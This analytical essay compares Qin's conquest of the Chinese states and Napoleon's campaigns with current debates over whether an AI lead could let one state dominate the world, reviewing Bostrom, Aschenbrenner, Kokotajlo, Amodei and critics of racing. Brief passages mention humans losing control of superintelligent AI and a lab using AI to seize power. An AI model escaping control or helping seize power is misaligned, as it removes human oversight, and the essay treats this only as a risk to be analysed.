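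Qi's neighbours had more reason to fear Qi than Qin. King Min of Qi kept expanding his territory, and Yan wanted revenge for Qi's interference in its internal troubles. In 284 BC Yan, Zhao, Han, Wei and Qin attacked Qi together and almost destroyed it. Hui argues that Qin became the unmistakable danger to the other states only after this.

By that date the others were already much weaker. Qin had wiped out the elite troops of Han and Wei in 293 BC, and after that neither was a great power. Qi recovered its independence in 279 BC but not its strength. In the same year Qin took the western half of Chu's territory.

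The attack of 284 BC was a successful act of balancing against Qi, but it also removed the power best placed to stop Qin. The theory that rivals restore the balance assumes they can tell which of several growing states most needs checking.

### The defeat of Zhao and the alliance of 247 BC

Zhao was the only neighbour still able to fight Qin alone. It had created an independent cavalry in 307 BC, but it used its new strength to conquer the middle-sized state of Zhongshan and to expand in the north. In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could concentrate on fighting Chu, and Zhao agreed, although Qin was by then clearly the most dangerous state.

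Qin attacked Zhao in 262 BC but could not break its army for two years. It then bribed high officials at Zhao's court to have the army's capable commander dismissed, and in 260 BC it won a crushing victory. Chu and Wei rescued Zhao's capital, Handan. But in 251 BC Yan attacked the weakened Zhao to take its land.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states could no longer match it even together. She adds that the outcome may still have been open for some time, because in 247 BC a coalition under a single commander, a general from Wei, defeated Qin's army and drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart.

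The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought the other states had no good choice left. Those that submitted to Qin lost their land piece by piece, while those that rescued weak neighbours wore out their own armies. The free-rider problem explains why coalitions did not form earlier, when they might have worked. It explains less about the years after 257 BC, when a state could reasonably conclude that joining a coalition would not save it.

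### Why coalitions stopped Wei and Qi but not Qin

Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, thinks Hui puts too much weight on domestic reform. The same seven states formed coalitions that broke the power of Wei and then of the state of Qi, so any explanation must account for why their coalitions against Qin did less. Qi Haixia attributes the difference to a taboo against violently annexing a great power, because doing so threatened the whole system. By the Warring States period, a great power could take cities from another great power, or swallow a medium-sized state, without provoking everyone. Wei and Qi broke the taboo and met fierce resistance. Qin took only pieces of its rivals until it was too strong to stop, so they misjudged its ambition and responded weakly. It also befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones, which kept Qi and Chu calm.

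The table follows Qi Haixia's list of coalitions.

| Date (BC) | Members | Target | Had the target violently annexed a large state? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Qi, Chu, Qin, Zhao | Wei | Yes | Success |
| 342 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Qin | Wei | Yes | Success |
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Qin | No | Failure |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Qin | No | Success |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Qin | No | Failure |
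| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Qin | No | Success |
| 284 | Qin, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Qi | Yes | Success |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Qin | Yes | Failure |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Qin | Yes | Success |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Qin | No | Success |
| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Qin | No | Failure |

Coalitions succeeded in four of the five cases where the target had crossed the line and in three of the six where it had not. That difference comes entirely from the three coalitions against Wei and Qi. Against Qin, coalitions succeeded half the time whether it had crossed the line (one of two) or not (three of six). A simpler explanation than the taboo is that the coalitions against Wei and Qi all had Qin's army on their side, which coalitions against Qin could not have.

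A second difficulty is that the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, who has written his own account of Qin's rise, denies that the taboo existed. He argues that none of the warring states saw the others as sovereign equals, so annexing territory broke no shared rule.

Qi Haixia's argument about the state of Qi is stronger. Qi led the resistance to Wei and fought Qin in 298 and 287 BC, but after it was nearly destroyed it became strictly neutral and stayed out of the last three coalitions. Qi Haixia compares the state's position with Britain's in the wars against Napoleon, since Qi was a first-class power on the edge of the system that could have held a coalition together. China had no such organiser after 284 BC. Chu was active against Qin, but Qi rarely joined it, and no coalition on the list included all six rivals.

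The coalitions counted as successes against Qin only pushed it back, whereas the five states that attacked Qi in 284 BC nearly destroyed it. A rising state with a strong administration can recover from an ordinary defeat, so stopping one for good may take a coalition willing to keep fighting after it has won.

### Why copying Qin did not save its rivals

Waltz expects states to copy what works, and for centuries the Chinese states did. Qin modelled its reforms on earlier programmes, especially Wei's, and Hui says it could learn from its rivals' long experience because it started late. All of its rivals adopted some of the same measures while Qin was rising, but none went as far.

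Qin's rivals had lost the means to innovate by the time they had the strongest reason to do so. Hui quotes the social theorist Jon Elster's observation that people in tight circumstances have the most motive to innovate and the least capacity. By 284 BC, every rival except Zhao had suffered terrible defeats. Qin made recovery harder with a policy of attacking "not only territory but also people", killing defeated soldiers in great numbers so that the loser could not rebuild its army. Han and Wei grew so demoralised that they gave up land without a fight.

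Qin's rivals also had little time to catch up, and imitation protects a state only if it takes less time than the leader needs to win. If Qin's reforms took generations to mature, as Pines suggests, a state that began to catch up after 284 BC had little hope of finishing before Qin defeated it. Zhao suffered its great defeat only 24 years later.

Castro raises a sharper objection in *The Chinese Case Against Balance of Power*, a review of Hui's 2005 book. Power is relative, so if every Chinese state was strengthening itself, the gains should cancel out, and it should be no easier for one strong state to conquer other strong states than for one weak state to conquer other weak ones. He suggests it might even be harder, since weak states are easy to conquer.

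Reforms that strengthen attacker and defender in the same proportion can still make conquest easier, provided that some of what conquest requires, such as building roads or learning to run a province, does not grow in step with the armies. Suppose the attacker can raise 40 units of strength and the defender 20, and that reaching and holding the defender's territory uses up 30. The attacker has 10 left and fails. If reforms triple what both can raise, to 120 and 60, and reaching and holding the territory still uses up 30, the attacker has 90 left and wins, although it is twice as strong as the defender in both cases. The need for food and fodder does grow with the armies, which limits the effect.

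This reply supports Hui on why conquest became more common in China, but it doesn't explain why Qin was the conqueror. To explain that, she has to claim that Qin's reforms went further than any other state's. Castro also objects that her argument is circular, because the final test of whether a state has strengthened itself seems to be that it dominates. That charge is too strong, since the sources show registers, conscription and ranks of merit independently of who won. But Hui has no measure of how much more of its people and wealth Qin could use than Zhao or Chu could in the same decade. Castro suggests testing the theory on states that dominated without such reforms, perhaps Philip's Macedonia, or that reformed without conquering their neighbours, such as the United States in the Western Hemisphere.

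He also thinks that size and the long-term rise and fall of states largely explain which states come to dominate. The Swiss cantons could have carried out every reform on Hui's list and still not dominated Europe. That seems right, and it narrows her claim. Reforms can raise a middle-ranking state to the top if it is already large enough to compete.

### Whether Qin had better weapons

Robert Gilpin, whose argument about the costs of expansion is one of Hui's two obstacles, had a technical explanation for Qin's success. He wrote in 1981 that the unification of China "was due to advances in the offense over the defense". In other words, changes in warfare had made territory easier to take than to hold, so the costs of conquest fell.

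Hui doubts that swords, spears and crossbows made universal domination possible. She asks, in effect, why the much more destructive artillery of early modern Europe did not do the same. This comparison weakens Gilpin's argument less than she thinks, because a weapon's advantage depends on the defences it faces. Even primitive weapons can favour attackers if walls and garrisons are more primitive still.

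A better objection is that an advantage for the offence helps every attacker. Such an advantage could explain why all seven states were seizing land, but it cannot explain why Qin ended up with all of it unless Qin had something the others lacked. Neither Gilpin's sentence nor Hui's reply identifies a weapon that only Qin had. The clearest military innovation in Hui's account of the period, the independent cavalry, belonged to Zhao, one of the states Qin defeated.

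New ways of fighting mattered more for how they changed the organisation of armies. Qi Haixia notes that as warfare changed, states gave up armies drawn from noble clans and began to conscript everyone. This required registers, grain and officials, and Qin had the most complete system for providing them. Its victory is therefore good evidence that a lead in organisation can end a balance of power, but weak evidence that a lead in technology can. Anyone who cites Qin as a precedent for domination through AI has to assume that AI would help a state mobilise as Qin's officials did.

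### Conquest, collapse and the empire that outlived Qin

In 236 BC Qin moved from seizing parts of other states to conquering them outright. Its strategist Li Si told King Zheng that the other rulers now obeyed Qin as though they governed its own prefectures, but that they might recover and form another coalition if he delayed. Qin's court had long feared this. The philosopher Xunzi had remarked that Qin had won for four generations yet worried constantly that the world would unite against it.

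Qin paid large bribes to keep the remaining states from helping one another while its armies moved. Those states fought alone, calling up men and women, adults and teenagers. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. For the war against Chu, King Zheng raised 600,000 soldiers from Qin's own population. If the chroniclers' number is roughly right, that was about 3 percent of everyone in the warring states, who numbered perhaps 20 million.

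By then, earlier seizures had reduced Han and Wei to the size of single prefectures and Chu and Zhao to about half their former size. Qin also benefited from its victims' reforms. These states had built administrations whose officials answered to the centre, so Qin could replace the people at the top and turn each country into new prefectures and counties. Because the reforms did not go as far as Qin's, they made the states easier to absorb without making them strong enough to resist.

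King Zheng declared himself First Emperor. No rival remained to balance against him, but the burdens of expansion did. He sent armies beyond several frontiers at once and supported them through military service, forced labour, a land tax and a head tax. Hui argues that once obedience meant hard labour, starvation or death, people had little to lose by rebelling. After the emperor died, revolts spread across the empire, and by 206 BC, fifteen years after completing the conquest, the dynasty had fallen. Qi Haixia blames the government's reliance on strategy and neglect of morality, an approach that had helped it defeat its enemies but then failed to win it any support.

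Gilpin's argument therefore proved true of the Qin dynasty, but too late to save the six states it had conquered. None of them returned for long. The Han dynasty rebuilt the empire on the First Emperor's administration, and later dynasties did the same. According to *How China Was Ruled* (The American Interest, 2008), they also kept much of Qin's Legalism, the doctrine of building state power through strict rules and harsh punishments, behind what one Chinese scholar called a Confucian façade.

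Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, a post on a political history blog, puts the average number of sovereign states between AD 1000 and 1799 at 1.5 in China and nearly 85 in Europe. The Chinese average is above one because China was sometimes divided, as it was after 1127, when the Jurchen, a people from the north-east, drove the Chinese court south. Hui objects to histories that treat unity as China's natural condition, but the empire was usually reunified after it broke up.

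The state's capacity to mobilise lasted less well. In 1069 an emperor and his minister Wang Anshi tried to build a national standing army and centralise the finances, much as Qin had done. Powerful officials with local family interests had undone the reforms by 1085. The Qing, the last dynasty, taxed no more than 1 percent of the economy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and its army could barely defend it when British steam warships arrived.

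## The dispute over whether advanced AI could let one state dominate

Qin needed more than a century of reform and war to end the balance of power in China. Some writers think AI could end the balance of power worldwide within a few years, or even months. They expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next and the leader's advantage grows. The leader would then use its AI to design and mass-produce new weapons, until it could easily disable every rival and stop all other AI programmes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls this view the "dominance doctrine".

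People who hold the dominance doctrine also assume that humans would keep control of a superintelligence. Those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine deny this. Others expect AI to take over much of the work people do, but not to give any country weapons that would let it prevail over all others.

### Bostrom's argument from a fast transition

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks whether the first project to build an AI more capable than people would be so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He thinks the answer depends mostly on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days or less, and a slow one decades or longer.

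Bostrom expects several projects to pursue the same goal, with the runner-up probably trailing by months or a few years. If the takeoff is shorter than that gap, the leader finishes before the runner-up's takeoff begins. With a six-month lead, a three-month takeoff would be over by then, but a two-year takeoff would be only a quarter complete. He also holds that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to overcome everyone who lacked one. He concludes that a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

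Critics mostly deny that the takeoff would finish before rivals could catch up. Segal writes that superintelligence "is not a given", because further progress will require new breakthroughs and different kinds of models, and unexpected bottlenecks could slow it. He doesn't rule out dominance, but he thinks AI's effect on world politics depends on how the technology develops.

Segal also points out that the winner might not be a state. A private laboratory that reached superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Bostrom's argument allows for this too, because it is about projects rather than states. A fast takeoff at a company in California would make the United States dominant only if the American government controlled the company.

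### Aschenbrenner's claim that months could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner applies the argument to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His case has three premises:

1. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is decisive, even between armies of similar size.
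3. The United States can get ahead and stay there, if it stops China from stealing its work.

He concludes that being one to three years ahead on superintelligence could give a state complete military dominance.

Aschenbrenner's evidence for the second premise is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The war supports his view of how a battle would go, but it is weaker evidence that one state could dominate others, because the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, though Aschenbrenner thinks AI could find and disable an enemy's.

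The comparison fits a lead of two or three years much better than a lead of months. If a century of progress happened in a decade, each calendar year would bring about ten ordinary years of progress. A two-year lead would then equal about 20 ordinary years, and a three-month lead only two and a half. For a three-month lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to run 80 times faster than normal.

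Aschenbrenner's claim that "mere months" could be decisive therefore also assumes that in those months the leader's AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that even the first superintelligences might be enough to win. They might, for instance, shut down an enemy's forces by hacking or threaten every enemy leader with small drones. He calls this plausible if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, a more cautious claim than many summaries of his view suggest.

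He is also less confident of the American lead than his critics sometimes imply. He argues that China can make good enough chips and can build power stations faster than the United States. Unless American laboratories improve their security, he expects China to steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, and catch up. Like his critics, he thinks rivals will copy the technology by default, but he believes the United States can prevent this.

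Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner would offer its rivals a deal rather than conquer China. They would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. This arrangement would be hegemony, backed by the United States' ability to dominate.

### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

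Bostrom's argument looks much weaker if AI improves gradually and many firms and countries share in the progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People often took this to mean that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, accepted Christiano's forecast but still put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

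He argues that since the Industrial Revolution, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He thinks Germany in 1939, for example, could have beaten all the countries of 1910 combined. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as 30 years was then, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. He thinks the leader could stay ahead for a few years by hoarding discoveries that rivals would have little time to steal.

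The German example is generous to his argument, because the tanks and aircraft of 1939 needed fuel and parts that the factories of 1910 could not have supplied in quantity. But Kokotajlo found a more serious problem in the last step and withdrew it, explaining in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that nobody else knows. If its rivals find 100 ideas a year, it is a year ahead. If they find 1,000 a year, it is only about five weeks ahead. Faster progress therefore shortens a lead in time, unless the leader is making much of the progress itself.

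He still defended the rest of the argument, including the claim that a short lead would be enough. He also guessed that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The review quotes Christiano, who doubted that a company could do this but agreed that a major power might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", so the two disagreed less about states than it had seemed.

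Neither man's view implies that a country should seek such a lead, and by 2026 Kokotajlo was recommending the opposite. According to the legal site Lawfare, which interviewed him, he co-wrote *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, in which the United States and China are highly open with each other about their AI research.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that an "entente" of democracies take the lead in AI. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, the entente would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain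 than fighting a stronger opponent.

In a 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei suggested that an intelligence explosion could make even a temporary lead permanent. The result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

This plan relies on other countries bandwagoning, as states often did with the leading sea power. They might be more reluctant to join a coalition whose AI would let it conquer them.

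Mateusz accepts that the plan is more specific than most, but denies that cutting off chips would keep China behind for long. In 2025 he thought China was not far behind and expected it to outgrow its dependence on foreign suppliers eventually. That would leave the coalition only a short time to make its lead permanent.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, disputes a different premise. His *The AGI Entente Delusion* argues that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides would cut corners on safety and both would lose massively if either reached the finish. If he is right, the leader would have no advantage to make permanent.

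Amodei's emphasis has since changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he doubted that social and political systems were mature enough to handle the power AI would give them. A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to the Hobbits and political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He noted that AI models had barely been able to write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms.

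A coalition that slowed down to let its institutions catch up would lose part of its lead unless its rivals slowed down too. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly for this reason. He argued that with a two-year lead the United States could slow down at dangerous moments, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin for safety.

### Why the lead might be too small

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), is the most systematic reply to the case for racing. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They argue that the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gains it, and that some other country is racing or probably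 will. They mainly dispute that AGI would bring a decisive advantage and that other countries are bound to race.

Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of AI that beats anything below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap may matter more than any single level. For example, AI at level 30 might dominate AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29. In that case, reaching AGI first would not be enough unless the leader was also far ahead at that point.

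The faster AI improves, the more levels a lead of a few months represents. If AI rises one level a month, a rival three months behind trails by three levels. If it rises one level a week, the same rival trails by 13, which is nearly the gap in their example. Kokotajlo's argument relies on this effect, which explains why so much of the dispute is about the speed of progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can accept the arithmetic and still deny that progress would speed up that much, or that the rival would remain three months behind.

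They give several reasons to expect a narrower gap. Pushing the frontier forward may be harder than catching up with it. They put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where the top level means protection against the best-equipped states, so rivals can steal a finished model. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's work or attack its data centres.

An intelligence explosion might still open a wide gap, but they argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a state that cannot control its AI has no decisive advantage. They do not claim to have settled the matter, partly because AI might help companies protect their models and nobody knows how far rivals would go to stop a leader.

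### Whether racing makes rivals race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two states, each of which either races or holds back. The table shows what one state gets under three sets of assumptions. Only the order of the numbers matters, since they are not estimates.

| What happens | As advocates of racing see it | Adding the risks of a race | Also doubting the decisive advantage |
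|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On the advocates' numbers, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. But if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Doubt about the decisive advantage lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, so a state that expects its rival to hold back no longer gains by racing.

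Even in the final column, racing is never the worse choice. It is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so the column alone doesn't show that a state should hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need a further premise, that one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 20 percent likely to hold back if the state races and 60 percent likely if the state holds back. Using the final column, the state can expect 1.4 from racing and 1.8 from restraint. If its choice doesn't affect the rival's, racing has the higher expected value.

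Some critics of racing argue that the choice to race matters, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too or be dominated. They also deny that a race had begun by 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were giving away many strong models. An advocate of racing can reply that China will race anyway once it sees what AI can do, as Aschenbrenner expects.

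The same two philosophers returned to the subject with Matthew Rendall, who studies international relations, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They still find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They accept that the first state to get there might replace a world of independent states with one dominated by a single power. But they object that by trying to get there first, the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI.

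Their argument about war bears most directly on the balance of power. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, and tests of those capabilities are often wrong. Two states could therefore disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. Threatened states would also find it harder to tell which rival to balance against if one could become the most dangerous without any visible change in its forces.

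Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that a rival might not strike first. Officials might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over its computer research would be an extraordinary step. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a strike would be especially likely if a government could see that its opponent's AI was already undergoing an intelligence explosion.

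### What a leader could do with its advantage

Rendall and colleagues direct their sharpest criticism at Aschenbrenner's endgame. He seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war. The United States would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner anticipates this objection, arguing that a rival certain to lose would prefer a deal, especially one that included a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would make safety a priority, and warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home.

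Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

1. Some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to be the first to have one.
3. The United States can get one soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing is its best option even after other countries respond.

He mainly doubts the third. He argues that if it is false, a race could leave both countries worse off, with powerful new weapons on each side and neither able to win.

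He also sees little reason to think the United States would attack China to preserve a large lead that was not decisive, since it did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to preserve its advantage. Most advocates of racing do not say how they would use the lead, and Amodei's bargain works only if China cannot catch up while it is being isolated.

This is a strong objection to a plan that depends on American restraint, but a weaker one to the claim that one state could dominate, because that claim would also be true if the leader were China or a less scrupulous American government.

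### The three disputed premises

The claim that advanced AI could let one state dominate requires all of the following:

1. The leader's advantage grows faster than rivals can copy it.
2. Rivals fail to act in time, whether by allying, sabotaging the leader's work or attacking.
3. The leader can turn its advantage into control over armed states.

Critics are right if any of these three premises is false. Someone who thinks each premise is 70 percent likely, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion a probability of about 34 percent. Confidence in dominance therefore requires high confidence in every premise.

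The premises also affect one another. A very fast intelligence explosion leaves rivals little time to copy the leader or combine against it, but rivals who see it coming have their strongest reason to attack early. Secrecy makes copying harder and may keep rivals from noticing the danger, but a secret lead cannot persuade them to give in. Both Aschenbrenner's deal and Amodei's bargain depend on rivals knowing that they have lost. Aschenbrenner wants to make his offer once an American victory is clear, partly to avoid last-ditch sabotage, but a rival might see that victory coming before the offer arrives.

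Qin met all three conditions, but none of its rivals could have destroyed its cities after losing the war. Today, even if nobody copied or interrupted a state's lead, a nuclear-armed rival would keep its weapons until the leading state disabled them or persuaded the rival to give them up.

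## Why no state conquered Europe as Qin conquered China

Several rulers tried to dominate Europe between 1495 and 1815, and Napoleon came closest. Victoria Hui argues that a state's capacity to mobilise decides whether it can overcome the balance of power. If she is right, European states should have mobilised less well than Qin for most of that period, and the state that mobilised best should have come closest to dominating Europe. The record fits both predictions, but it also fits several explanations that have little to do with mobilisation.

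### Kings who rented their armies

The first great contenders were the kings of France and the Habsburgs, a dynasty whose lands included Spain, Austria and the Low Countries. Both relied on what Hui calls self-weakening expedients, above all loans, the sale of offices and mercenaries supplied by contractors. This gave them big armies quickly, but Hui argues that they achieved little. A general could not trust mercenaries to manoeuvre on their own, or trust one contractor to help another in battle.

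Kings also ran out of money. Contractors wanted payment every month, while taxes came in gradually over the year, and artillery made every campaign more expensive. Kings often missed payments, which led to mutinies and defections. Lenders who doubted that a king would repay them demanded the right to collect his taxes themselves for years ahead.

A government that could not tax its own subjects without middlemen had little hope of taxing new ones, so conquest did not fund further conquest as it had for Qin. Wars usually ended with borders close to where they began, and only small territories risked losing their independence. The historian Paul Kennedy compared France and the Habsburgs to "punch-drunk boxers", too exhausted to finish each other off. For about a century and a half, Europe's balance of power lasted largely because the states that threatened it were weak.

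France had started out differently. In 1445, during his struggle to recover his kingdom from the English, Charles VII created Europe's first standing army, twenty companies of heavy cavalry, and raised taxes steeply. But he still hired mercenaries as infantry and sold offices. When his successors invaded Italy in 1494, they chose to rely on mercenaries and the sale of offices because these methods were quicker. The methods were hard to give up, since a king who wanted an office back had to compensate its owner. The Habsburgs adopted them to compete, which left both dynasties weaker.

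Dingxin Zhao (2006), reviewing Hui's book in *在西方比较历史方法的阴影下* ("In the Shadow of the Western Comparative-Historical Method"), doubts that the kings had much choice. He imagines Louis XIV reading Shang Yang and deciding to follow his advice. Qin's reformers had only a declining nobility to defeat, but Louis would have faced the nobles, a powerful Church and the middle class of the towns. Many European towns had won some independence before wars between states grew intense. For a time, their wealth made hiring soldiers an effective way to fight, and it let townspeople bargain with kings who needed money.

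Hui's own explanation, given in a review of Dingxin Zhao's later book, is similar. It traces the different choices to whether trade expanded before or after the state system formed. On either account, European kings, unlike Chinese rulers, had lenders they could borrow from when their great wars began. If so, mobilisation capacity depends partly on earlier economic history, which makes it harder for a government to acquire at will.

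### How Napoleon came close

Foreign armies ravaged Brandenburg-Prussia in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. It started late, with fewer debts and fewer government offices that had been sold than the older powers had. It reformed its administration, and a century later it defeated Austria. Russia also reformed, and it beat Sweden in 1709.

The French Revolution went much further. It abolished the old expedients along with the monarchy, and the new government ruled the provinces directly, conscripted men throughout the country and made taxation national. It also promoted people by merit, which allowed Napoleon to rise. Like Qin's rulers, he was good at dividing his opponents, and several times he organised most of Europe against a single enemy.

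Hui gives six reasons why Napoleon still failed, and most of them stem from France's late start. France had to invent almost from scratch the kind of measures Qin could borrow from its rivals. The Revolution also frightened every government in Europe, whereas Qin's reforms had caused little alarm. And most of the lands Napoleon conquered lacked the working administrations that had made Qin's victims easy to absorb.

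Napoleon also depended on allies. In 1812 he gathered 600,000 troops to invade Russia, and allies supplied half of them. Qin had raised as many from its own people to invade Chu. If these figures are right, France sent about 1.2 percent of its 25 million people to Russia, while Qin sent at least 3 percent of its people to Chu. The real gap was probably smaller, because France was also fighting in Spain and the ancient chroniclers may have exaggerated the size of Qin's army.

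Napoleon could not slaughter defeated armies as Qin did, because he might later need his enemies as allies. Prussia, Russia and Austria rebuilt their forces and turned on him, while disbanded Spanish soldiers fought a guerrilla war against the French occupation. Hui's last reason for Napoleon's failure is that Britain could pay his allies to desert him.

The political scientist John Vasquez argues that overexpansion, not balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that a ruler who wants a whole continent must eventually attack neutrals and friends, as Qin did, so what matters is how well he plans it. This is a fair reply, but it makes the invasion of Russia look more necessary than it was, because Napoleon could have stopped at hegemony.

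### British money

Around 1700 Britain developed a system of public credit, in which the government borrowed directly from the general population instead of giving a few financiers the right to its taxes. *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (Whiteneck 2001) puts British payments to allies at £9.5 million from 1793 to 1802 and £23.25 million from 1803 to 1812. France, which still carried the old monarchy's debts, could not match this.

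Hui counts public credit as a self-strengthening reform, although no Chinese state had anything like it. Dingxin Zhao treats Britain as a counterexample to her theory. Louis XIV centralised France, but France repeatedly lost to Britain, where Parliament limited the king. Zhao argues that once Britain's ruling groups had agreed in Parliament, the government could often raise more revenue than France's. Relying on money to fight wars also gave states a reason to encourage trade and better weapons. The supposedly self-weakened Europeans came to rule most of the world without ever uniting their own continent.

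Hui can answer that her test is whether a state raises resources itself rather than through middlemen, and that Britain's use of credit meets it. That seems right, but it means states can gain mobilisation capacity in very different ways, by conscripting peasants or by persuading investors to lend. States in ancient China could not borrow from investors, as Dingxin Zhao points out, so they all had to rely on conscription. The United States, where private firms hold the lead in AI, looks more like Britain than like Qin.

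### Whether Europe balanced against Napoleon at all

Hui thinks Europe resisted France more firmly than China resisted Qin. Other scholars argue that Europe resisted little until the end. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that Napoleonic France threatened the international system as much as the Soviet Union later did, yet other states did not balance against France until 1813. They draw on the historian Paul Schroeder, who found that threatened governments often sided with France or tried to stay out of the conflict. The political scientist Randall Schweller adds that states may join the stronger side for profit, even when they are not threatened.

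Rosecrance and Lo explain this as a series of games between Napoleon and each possible opponent. Every French victory made his next threat more believable, and he offered rewards to states that stayed out of British-led coalitions. With no British army on the continent to help them, these states found taking the reward tolerable.

Whiteneck replies that they start their account too late and treat defeated states as if they had chosen to make terms with France. France had threatened its neighbours since 1792, and most of the states that made terms with it had fought and lost first. Austria made peace after losing at Austerlitz in 1805, Prussia submitted after Jena in 1806, and Russia came to terms after Friedland in 1807. He lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition, and seven of them followed a defeat, an invasion or an occupation. On another, Spain left because it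 was threatened with invasion. The other two departures, both in 1800, came from a quarrel over Poland and Tsar Paul's hostility to Britain.

Whiteneck also adds Britain to the game. France either threatens a continental state or offers it a reward, and the state either joins the coalition or stays out. He ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and France always does better by threatening. Without British leadership, a threatened state gets 2 by staying out and 1 by joining, so it stays out. With British troops and money behind it, it gets 4 by joining and 1 by staying out, so it joins.

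These numbers express Whiteneck's claim but do not test it. Between 1792 and 1815, Britain spent 22 years at war with France, while Russia spent 13.5, Austria 13 and Prussia 8. Britain's participation alone therefore cannot explain why the others joined and left the war. Whiteneck has to rely on how much help Britain gave, which fits the record only in part. British subsidies could persuade Austria to fight but could not ensure that it won. They more than doubled after 1803, yet Napoleon won his greatest victories in the next few years.

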